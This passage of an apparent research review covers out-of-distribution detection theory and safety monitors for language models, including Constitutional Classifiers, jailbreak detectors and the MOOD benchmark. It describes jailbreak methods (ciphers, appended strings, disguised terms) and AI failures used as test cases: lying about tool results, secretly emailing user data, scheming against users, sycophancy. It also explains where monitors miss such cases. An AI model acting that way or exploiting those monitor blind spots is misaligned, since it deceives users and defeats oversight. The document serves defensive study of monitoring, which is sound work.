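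This is impossible when the two distributions overlap. Suppose π is one half, inputs from the single familiar class are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3. A rule that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and a rule that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so the right side is 0. But half of all inputs fall between 1 and 2, where the two kinds are equally common. Any single rule gets half of those wrong, so the left side is 0.25.

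If the collection includes every possible situation, it includes overlaps like this one, and detection isn't learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that it can also be unlearnable when the distributions never overlap. The result covers sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because they can include or exclude two points in all four combinations, but no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, but it doesn't guarantee this for detection if some rule accepts infinitely many inputs and every input has some rule that flags it. The researchers proved similar results for AUROC.

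*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no method works in every situation where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, even if the learner can choose any rule and keep drawing examples for as long as it needs. The theorem ignores class labels, so the only correct answers are "familiar" and "unfamiliar".

For example, suppose a familiar source draws from a million numbers chosen at random between 0 and 1, and an unfamiliar source draws from a different million, with no overlap. A learner that has seen a thousand of the familiar numbers can recognize those, but it has no way to tell which source any other number came from.

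Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no method can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) in every such situation, where π is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If π is 10%, this limit is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 10%.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

These results concern the worst case over an enormous collection of situations, so they need not apply if we make assumptions about the data. The table summarizes what Garov and Chaudhuri proved. In the second column, the learner can keep drawing examples until it has enough. In the third, the designer must set the number of examples in advance, and that number must be enough for every situation in the collection.

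| Assumption | Learnable if the learner decides when to stop? | Learnable with a number set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
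| No overlap, and a convex familiar region whose inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The simplest method uses the gap. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than 0.5 away from the familiar region, the detector can accept everything within 0.5 of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbor detector succeeds in the limit if there is a gap, the input space is bounded, and the familiar classes are learnable.

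Requiring the density of familiar inputs to change gradually has a similar effect, because the density must then become small before the unfamiliar region begins. The detector can therefore avoid that region by accepting inputs only where familiar ones are reasonably dense.

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For such a region, the detector can safely accept everything between training examples. In two dimensions, this is the smallest convex shape around them. But suppose almost all of the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle. The shape is then a polygon inside the circle and touches the edge only at the training examples, so the detector flags almost every new familiar input. Assuming a density rules out this case, because a thin edge then can't hold so much of the probability.

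Fang and colleagues found another case in which detection is learnable, for fully connected ReLU networks and several standard scores, including confidence and energy. If the two distributions don't overlap, some network design makes detection learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. There are 256^3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images, for example. But the result is little practical help, because a related theorem for a single familiar class requires the set of rules to include almost every possible way of dividing those images in two.

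Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms. This gives some support to naming dangers in advance, but an assumption such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is much weaker than a list of dangers. The designer only has to know roughly how far away the unfamiliar inputs are, not what they are. Real data may not have such a gap. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a network trained without dogs gave dogs almost the same features as cats, which leaves no gap in feature space.

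### Abstaining where possible answers disagree

A system that can abstain doesn't have to recognize every unfamiliar input, because answering one correctly does no harm. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that the best score for deciding whether to answer is an input's density among inputs the classifier gets right, divided by its density among inputs it gets wrong. The classifier's confidence, if calibrated, ranks inputs in the same order. But both densities depend on the inputs the system receives in use, and calibration on the training distribution doesn't guarantee calibration on those.

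*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for arbitrary test inputs. The learner sees labeled training examples and then the unlabeled test inputs. It must make few mistakes on the test inputs, and it may abstain on only a small share of inputs from the training distribution. Abstention on the test inputs has no fixed limit, since it may be right to abstain on most of them.

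Intervals on a line illustrate this. Suppose a vaccine stays safe within some unknown range of storage temperatures. In the training data, it is safe at 4, 5 and 6 degrees and unsafe at 1 and 9. Every interval that fits these data includes all temperatures from 4 to 6 and excludes those at or below 1 and at or above 9. The intervals differ only between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9. If the system abstains there, it makes no mistakes, whatever temperatures an attacker submits.

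This usually means abstaining on few ordinary inputs, because few of them fall in a stretch with no training examples. If a stretch contained 1% of ordinary inputs, the chance that 1,000 training examples would all miss it would be about 1 in 23,000.

The system also answers "unsafe" at 500 degrees, an input so unlike its training data that an OOD detector would flag it. The answer is right because the designer has assumed that the safe temperatures form an interval. Whether the system can reliably answer depends on whether the classifiers that fit the data disagree about the input, not on how unusual the input is.

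### Why the learner needs to see the test inputs

The simple rule breaks down if all the training examples have the same label. Suppose the vaccine was unsafe at every whole degree from 1 to 10. There might still be a narrow safe range between two of these, or beyond either end, so intervals that fit the data disagree about every temperature except the ten in the training set. Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that abstaining wherever there is disagreement can mean abstaining on every test input, even if nothing has changed since training.

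The system can solve this problem by looking at the test inputs. Suppose there are 60, with 42 between 3 and 4 degrees and at most two in any other gap between training temperatures. The system can abstain between 3 and 4 and answer "unsafe" everywhere else. The safe range contains none of the training temperatures, so it fits inside a single gap, and the system makes at most two mistakes.

Now suppose the system must choose where to abstain before it sees any test inputs. To be useful on ordinary inputs, it has to answer in most of the gaps. If the safe range lies in a gap where the system answers, an attacker who knows this can keep submitting the same temperature, and every answer will be wrong. No choice made in advance prevents this, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues call unlabeled test inputs absolutely necessary.

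The designer therefore doesn't have to describe the danger in advance, but the system needs a sample of it before giving its final answers. That is realistic for a website that reviews each day's uploads for prohibited images, but not for a car that has to react to the first strange object it sees. A later review of the car's data could still show that something new had appeared.

### The general algorithm and its bounds

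For sets of classifiers more complicated than intervals, Goldwasser and colleagues use an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labeled examples.
2. Look for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a chosen share r of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and go back to step 2.
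4. Otherwise stop, and use h for everything that remains.

The true labeling rule is one of the candidates in step 2, since it agrees with h on the training data. When the search stops, the true rule therefore disagrees with h on at most a share r of the test inputs, so h is wrong on at most that share. Each earlier round removes more than a share r of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/r rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, and because the final rule combines so few classifiers, it rarely abstains on new ordinary inputs.

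With n training examples, n test inputs, a VC dimension of d and a chance q that the guarantee fails, one can set

r = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/q) / n

The rate of accepted mistakes on future inputs from the test distribution is then at most 2r, and the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs is at most r. For intervals, d is 2. If q is 1%, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee at most 26% accepted mistakes and 13% abstention. A million of each lower these limits to about 3% and 1.5%. For a large neural network, d can easily exceed the number of examples, which makes the bound useless.

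A system's abstention rate on test inputs is at most its rate on ordinary inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If a fifth of a hospital's scans now come from a new machine and the rest are unchanged, the distance is at most 0.2, so the abstention rate rises by at most about 20 percentage points.

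A similar guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and replaces any number of the test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of classifiers, no algorithm can improve the bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that a single fixed rule correctly labels both the training and the test inputs, and that this rule belongs to the set the learner searches. A system trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans can satisfy this assumption, since a scan with signs of COVID-19 is abnormal by the old definition. The assumption fails when a cat-or-dog classifier is shown an airplane, because neither label is correct. It also fails if the correct labels change after training, as when a new law changes which images are illegal.

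Goldwasser and colleagues relax the assumption slightly by allowing the best rule in the set to err at a rate of up to η on both distributions. Then no method can always keep both mistakes and abstentions below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm on eight handwritten lowercase letters. In one test, half of the inputs were capitals. In the other, an attacker found one misclassified example of each letter and submitted thousands of nearly identical copies. The system learned to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstained on those that clearly belonged to the test set. It made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that chooses when to abstain without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% with the capitals but 77% with the repeated letters.

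### Cheaper abstention and faster algorithms

Kalai and Kanade keep the assumption of one fixed labeling rule but put a price on abstaining. If a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs c, their algorithm chooses where to abstain so as to minimize the highest total cost that any classifier consistent with the training data could imply. The expected cost per test input is at most

c × (total variation distance) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

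With intervals, 10,000 examples, a distance of 0.2 and abstentions counted a tenth as heavily as mistakes, this comes to 0.026. The second term shrinks much faster than Rejectron's bound as n grows, because the algorithm no longer has to limit abstention on ordinary inputs separately. Kalai and Kanade also give an efficient version for linear regression, which requires the average label to be the same linear function of the input in training and in use.

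Both classification algorithms repeatedly search for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on a set of labeled examples, which can take far too long even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives faster algorithms that assume the training inputs follow a well-understood distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For linear classifiers, this reduces the running time from exponential in a power of the number of features to a power of that number, with an exponent that increases as the target error gets smaller.

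The main step removes outliers. Suppose the training inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the test inputs sit 20 units away in one direction. The average squared value of the test inputs in that direction is then about 21 instead of 1. The algorithm searches for averages that are too large, including those of more complicated polynomials of the features, and abstains on the region that causes them. Almost no training inputs fall in that region, so the algorithm rarely abstains on inputs like them.

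For linear classifiers, the fastest version assumes that one linear rule gives the correct labels in both training and use. Goel and colleagues also cover cases where no single rule is perfect. If the best rule's errors on the two distributions add up to λ, and the system may abstain on a share η of ordinary inputs, the guaranteed error is proportional to λ/η, plus a small term. Allowing less abstention therefore weakens the guarantee.

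A related approach accepts or rejects the whole test distribution at once, by comparing averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the test inputs with those of the training distribution. If they match well enough, the classifier's error is guaranteed to be low. If they don't, the system abstains on every input. This would suit a hospital deciding whether to use a model. Earlier tests could reject a hospital's data because of a tiny difference, so Goel and colleagues designed tests that tolerate a shift about as large as the target error. Here too, the guarantee holds only if one rule labels both the training and test data well, because a change in what the labels mean can't be detected from unlabeled inputs.

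### Stopping partway through a task

A robot or a game-playing program makes many decisions in a row, and an early mistake can lead it into situations it has never seen. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program is shown what the expert did in a training environment. It also gets recordings of the situations the same expert encountered in a new environment, but not the expert's actions there. For example, dashcam videos from another city show the road but not the steering.

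The learner picks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the demonstrations, and a small group of others that also fit. It follows the first policy until one of the others would act differently, then stops. The theorem replaces the assumption of correct labels with the assumptions that the same expert generated both sets of recordings and that the expert's policy is among those the learner considers.

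Applying Rejectron separately to every step would require many more recordings for longer tasks. Goel and colleagues avoid this by checking each task as a whole. For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed depends on how many policies the learner considers and on the largest possible total loss in a task. The task's length matters only through these two quantities. With enough recordings, the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. If the best available policy sometimes deviates from the expert, the guarantee weakens with the square root of the probability of a deviation during a task.

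The researchers tested a practical approximation in which the expert takes over as soon as the learner stops. The table shows how much of the performance gap between learner and expert this closed.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
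| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The other policies' ability to disagree with the first one mattered a great deal. In BipedalWalker, near copies of the first policy closed only 16% of the gap. The careful selection of policies that the theory calls for mattered less, since a random group did about equally well in every task except Pendulum.

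The method also failed after a single shove at the start of BipedalWalker, where it closed none of the gap because the situations that followed looked much like those in training. If a shift is large enough, the learner may stop in nearly every episode, which is safe only if someone can always take over. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of an expert in the new environment may not exist before deployment. Without them, the learner has nothing to check its policies against.

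## Blocking known harms or flagging unusual text in language models

A company that runs a chatbot has to find a few harmful conversations among very many harmless ones. Companies usually use a guard model, a classifier trained on examples of known harms to label conversations safe or unsafe. Some researchers would rather model ordinary text and flag whatever differs from it, as OOD detectors do for images. Tests published in 2026 compare the two approaches on harms missing from the training data.

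### Training on a list of harms

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs for guard models. In one, the designer attaches a small classifier to a pretrained language model and trains it on conversations labeled safe or unsafe, so that it outputs the probability that a conversation is unsafe. In the other, used by Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the model learns to write out its reasoning about a conversation before labeling it.

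A designer could fill the training set with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. But attackers keep inventing new ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore specify the forbidden content instead of the attack:

1. Write a "constitution" that lists categories of harmful and permitted content. It might permit questions about how vaccines work, for example, and forbid instructions for growing a dangerous virus.
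2. Use the constitution to generate a large set of artificial training examples.
3. Vary these examples, and add many harmless prompts and answers to keep false positives low.
4. Train one classifier to check what the user writes and another to check the model's answer while the model is still writing it.

An attacker can hide a request in a story or a cipher, but the answer is useful to the attacker only if it contains the forbidden instructions, and the output classifier can check for those. Similarly, the rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest specified the mistake that attackers had to cause and left the method open.

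Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computation and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. According to Anthropic's account of the next generation, people who tried to break the system for a reward found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many queries.

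The newer version, which Cunningham and colleagues (2026) present in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This makes disguised answers easier to catch. For instance, if a user has asked the model to call a chemical "flour", the answer may look like a recipe when read without the request. To save computation, the system runs its most demanding classifier only on content that a first check has flagged. It also uses probes, which read the language model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system needs a fortieth of the computation of a simpler version that judges whole exchanges, and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

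That is strong evidence against universal jailbreaks for the listed harms. But some attack may still have gotten a detailed answer to one or two of the questions, which could be enough for a person who needs only one answer. The test also doesn't cover harms missing from the constitution.

### Retraining after a new attack

A written list is easy to update. Sharma and colleagues note that when threats change, a designer can revise the constitution and generate new training data from it. Anthropic can also respond to a particular attack. In July 2026, Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked a known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had already led the US government to impose export controls.

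Dai, Xiang and colleagues propose this kind of quick repair for image classifiers. The 99% figure is for an attack the defender already knew about, so we can infer little from it about the next attack.

Companies can try to find attacks before outsiders do. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of using its own methods to find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list this goal as completed on October 6, 2026, after a comparison of an automated system with several months of reward programs on the biological weapons classifiers.

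*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect misuse in real conversations. After each of Claude's answers, a short instruction prompts it to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

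These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't include harms that both missed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, which is more telling. A capable model can apply a broad policy to a case that nobody gave as an example, without treating the case as suspicious just because it is new.

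Retraining on a new attack can also make a detector worse at catching others, as it did for the image classifiers. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond AUROC* for MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's internal representation in a language model with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples resembling SAA, an attack that appends a specially chosen string to a request. The table gives recall at a 5% false positive rate.

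| Language model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Eleven other attacks, before | Eleven other attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

The new examples worked as intended on three models, though they slightly worsened other results, but on Mistral they made every result worse. A trained guard model may cope better with new examples than MTK, which is a much simpler system, but the experiment is a good reason to rerun all the old tests after every update.

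### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, want to end this cycle of attack and repair. They argue that safe prompts occupy a fairly concentrated region in a space that represents meaning, and that attacks have to leave that region to work. If so, a detector can learn the region from safe text alone and catch attacks nobody has thought of. Their method, T3, works like this:

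1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts from public sets of instructions and conversations.
2. Run each prompt through three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Give each safe prompt a neighborhood that just reaches its kth nearest safe prompt. For a new prompt, record whether it falls in any of these neighborhoods, and in how many.
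4. Give the new prompt a neighborhood too, which reaches its kth nearest neighbor among the other prompts being tested. Record whether it contains any safe prompts, and what share of them.
5. This gives four numbers for each embedding model, or twelve in all. Fit a statistical model to the twelve numbers for safe prompts, and flag a new prompt if its numbers are unlikely.

The detector reaches an AUROC of about 0.9 with only 1,000 safe prompts as examples. Checking every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) while a small language model generated its answers added at most 6% to the running time.

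T3's lead isn't uniform, although Ganguly and colleagues describe its results as state of the art across 18 benchmarks. For each of nine test sets, the table compares one version of T3 with whichever guard model or commercial moderation service did best on that set.

| Test set | AUROC, T3 | AUROC, best other safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
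| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.84 |

T3 does very well on abusive language but much less well on several sets of harmful requests, where tools trained on lists of harms do better.

The paper's headline number is a false positive rate of 2.0% on OffensEval, against 75.2% for a guard model called DuoGuard. DuoGuard wasn't the strongest competitor, since a commercial service in the same comparison had a rate of 51.7%. Ganguly and colleagues define the rate as the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but the published figures for at least two test sets don't fit that definition. One set has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and its published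 rate of 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. Another has 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, and its rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46.

The figures therefore probably follow the other convention and give the share of harmful prompts the detector misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, the OffensEval result is still very good, but the detector flags 5% of safe prompts rather than 2%.

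Step 4 raises a further doubt because a prompt's score depends on which other prompts are in the test. Without the two numbers from that step, the published error rates rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. In a benchmark, harmful prompts arrive together and are often each other's nearest neighbors. Their neighborhoods are small and contain few safe prompts, which makes them easy to spot. A single harmful prompt among thousands of ordinary ones would have ordinary neighbors, so this signal might well be weaker in real use.

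### Does harmful text have to be unusual?

The case for T3 rests on the premise that attacks must be atypical. Some certainly are. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that flags stretches of text with high perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, for example, the perplexity is 10. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, the detector caught every SAA prompt on three of four language models, because the added strings look like gibberish. But its average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak, many of which use fluent English, was only 9% to 17%.

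T3 compares prompts by meaning rather than wording, so a fluent prompt can be atypical if few safe prompts are about anything similar. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as questions from a curious student, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.98. The result is encouraging, but the test included only 46 attacks, and the safe prompts came from a different collection.

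A harmful request need not be unusual in meaning either. A careful parent might ask "Which household chemicals are dangerous to mix?", and someone with bad intentions can ask it in the same words. No detector that looks only at the prompt can tell them apart. Harmless requests on rare topics can also look unusual. A toxicologist's ordinary questions, for example, may resemble nothing in a collection of everyday instructions.

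Most of the T3 results can't settle the matter because the safe and harmful test texts came from different sources. The safe texts were held-out prompts from the training collections, which consist largely of tidy instructions to an assistant. The harmful texts came from other benchmarks, including collections of abusive posts. A detector could separate the two by recognizing the source, much as an image detector can learn to recognize one dataset. For instance, T3 got an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about human resources, but a detector that flagged every question about human resources would also have done very well. In another test, the researchers counted a prompt as harmful if it was written in an adversarial style, even if the request was harmless.

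Two tests drew both kinds of text from a single source, with very different results. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. T3 trained on 3,500 of these and separated the rest from toxic prompts with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, while DuoGuard scored 0.93. On HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers in which people preferred one to the other, every method, including T3, scored close to chance.

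Ganguly and colleagues blame the second result on the data, since the preferred answers also contain a lot of profanity and the two answers in a pair are often nearly identical. That explanation is fair, but it also means that someone has to decide what counts as safe and remove everything else before T3 is trained. The list of harms is therefore still partly needed, as a rule for cleaning the training data. According to the paper's appendix, HH-RLHF was itself one of the sources of the 40,000 safe prompts.

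Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) rely on a list more openly in *SelfGuard*. Their detector checks prompts that combine images and text. They present it as out-of-distribution detection and train it without real attacks. Instead, they create artificial ones by mismatching pictures and captions, inserting deceptive templates, and adding harmful concepts from a written policy. They say the concepts don't have to cover every harm, because a new harm should also activate some of them unusually strongly. That is plausible for harms related to the listed ones.

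### MOOD: seven kinds of failure kept out of training

A fair comparison requires harms that the guard model has never seen. Existing guard models have trained on so much data that such harms are hard to find, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

The main training set has 85,164 conversations. Feng and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, had a language model answer them with different degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to judge the results safe or unsafe. Then they tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of training:

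- jailbreaks, such as a harmful request in a simple cipher
- lying about tools, as when an assistant reports that it created a playlist although the function returned an error
- hidden tool use, as when an assistant secretly emails a user's data to someone else
- computer code with security flaws
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning includes plans to harm the user without raising suspicion
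- extreme sycophancy, meaning flattery at the expense of the truth
- controlling answers, which subtly push users toward harming themselves

A language model checked the samples for leaks from the training data and found few matches, most of them false positives. The underlying language models were probably trained on text about many of these failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later, specialized training.

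They added two OOD detectors to the guard model. One measured perplexity, using a language model trained on the safe conversations. The other measured the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal activations and those of the safe conversations. The combined score was

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

where λ was the largest value that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. The researchers didn't use any of the seven unseen failures to choose it. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. These are the recalls for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

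| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
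| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar harms. Over the seven unseen failures alone, the guard model caught 31.3%, and adding both detectors raised this to 39.2%. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks. On the two tool failures and insecure code, no method in the comparison caught as much as 20%. An ensemble of five guard models did no better than one, because their scores were highly correlated.

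Perplexity missed the tool failures because it averages over the whole conversation. If 195 tokens have a perplexity of 5 and the five tokens that contain the lie have a perplexity of 50, the average is only 6.1. Sycophantic answers are easier to catch because they contain flattery throughout.

The Mahalanobis detector has a different weakness. In one of the larger guard models, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line in activation space, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell along the same line, so the detector added little there. The guard model may not represent differences that its training didn't require, just as the image classifier gave dogs and cats the same features.

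The detectors also helped smaller models compete with larger ones. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.7% with both detectors, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 36.0% without them. The gain was less reliable for other models. Adding both detectors to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 raised its average only from 40.4% to 40.8%, perhaps because the researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for its size.

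### Would a longer list do as well?

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's restricted set contains, and a long enough list might teach a guard model to recognize harm in general. To check this, Feng and colleagues added some of the seven failures to the training data and tested on the others.

The table shows recall on each failure when it was missing from training. For the third column, the researchers trained six guard models, each with one of the other failures added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it. For the last column, they trained one guard model with all six failures added.

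| Failure left out of training | Original guard model | Any of six models with one addition each | One model with all six additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
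| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

If variety itself taught the model something general, the last column should be clearly higher than the third. It is clearly higher for hidden tool use and scheming, but not for most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures, but that designers shouldn't rely on it alone.

That conclusion may undervalue longer lists of harms. Each of the six models in the third column can flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they might flag as many as 6%, while the single model flags 1%. The single model also averages 51.8% over the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with two OOD detectors. The same was true for all six language models in the study. In this benchmark, adding harms to the list helped catch unlisted harms more than detecting unfamiliar text did.

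Part of that advantage comes from overlap, since lying about tools and hiding their use are closely related. A designer can't count on the list including something similar to the next failure. Insecure code had no close match on the list, and recall on it stayed below 2%. But the OOD detectors did better than the longer list on jailbreaks and slightly better on sycophantic and controlling answers. Feng and colleagues didn't report results for the two approaches combined.

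### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Unfamiliar text is often harmless. To measure how often their monitors would flag it, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis and perplexity | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

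The last row favors OOD detection, because twenty examples removed most of the false alarms while average recall on the harmful sets stayed at 44.8%. The designer didn't have to anticipate Swahili speakers, because their conversations would quickly dominate the flagged list and a person could mark some as safe. But other languages, professions and hobbies might each need their own safe examples, and the people affected would get false alarms until those were added.

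The guard model's 0.0% is weak evidence that it interpreted the conversations correctly, because it may label almost anything in Swahili safe. Feng and colleagues didn't test harmful conversations in Swahili, so we don't know whether it does, or whether the 20 examples also made harmful Swahili look familiar.

Ganguly and colleagues seem to report the opposite, saying that T3, trained only on English, works consistently across more than 14 languages. On one benchmark its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. But the texts in other languages were all harmful, and the safe texts came from the OpenAssistant collection. If those safe texts were in English, as the description of T3 suggests, a detector that flagged all non-English text would have scored very well in every language except English.

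The two papers measured different errors. In the T3 experiment, the detector caught harmful text in other languages, while in the Swahili experiment, a similar kind of detector flagged harmless text in another language. A detector that treats any foreign language as suspicious would produce both results. Ruling this out requires testing on harmful and harmless text in the same language, preferably from the same source.

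### One harmful conversation in 10,000

Even a false positive rate of 1% can be far too high. Let π be the share of conversations that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Then

P(harmful | flagged) = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, and one in 10,000 is harmful. With MOOD's best average recall of 45.7% and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would flag about 46 of the 100 harmful conversations, along with about 10,000 harmless ones.

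| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | about 46 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flagged conversation in 220 is harmful. If a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing all those flagged among the million conversations takes about 335 hours. The system still misses 54 harmful conversations. With the same number of false alarms, the guard model alone would catch about 39 harmful conversations, so adding the two OOD detectors catches seven more.

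This calculation understates false alarms, because the 1% applies only to familiar conversations. If one harmless conversation in 100 were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the monitor with both detectors would flag nearly all of these too, roughly doubling the number of false alarms.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also remove most of the benefit of OOD detection. Feng and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, both detectors together raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

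Suppose a slower but better classifier checks every conversation the monitor flags, keeping 90% of the harmful ones and dismissing 99% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 41 harmful conversations and 100 false alarms, which people could easily review. This is a reason to use cascades like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. However, the second classifier has to identify harm in unfamiliar conversations, and if it was trained on the same list as the guard model, it may dismiss the cases the OOD detector was meant to find.

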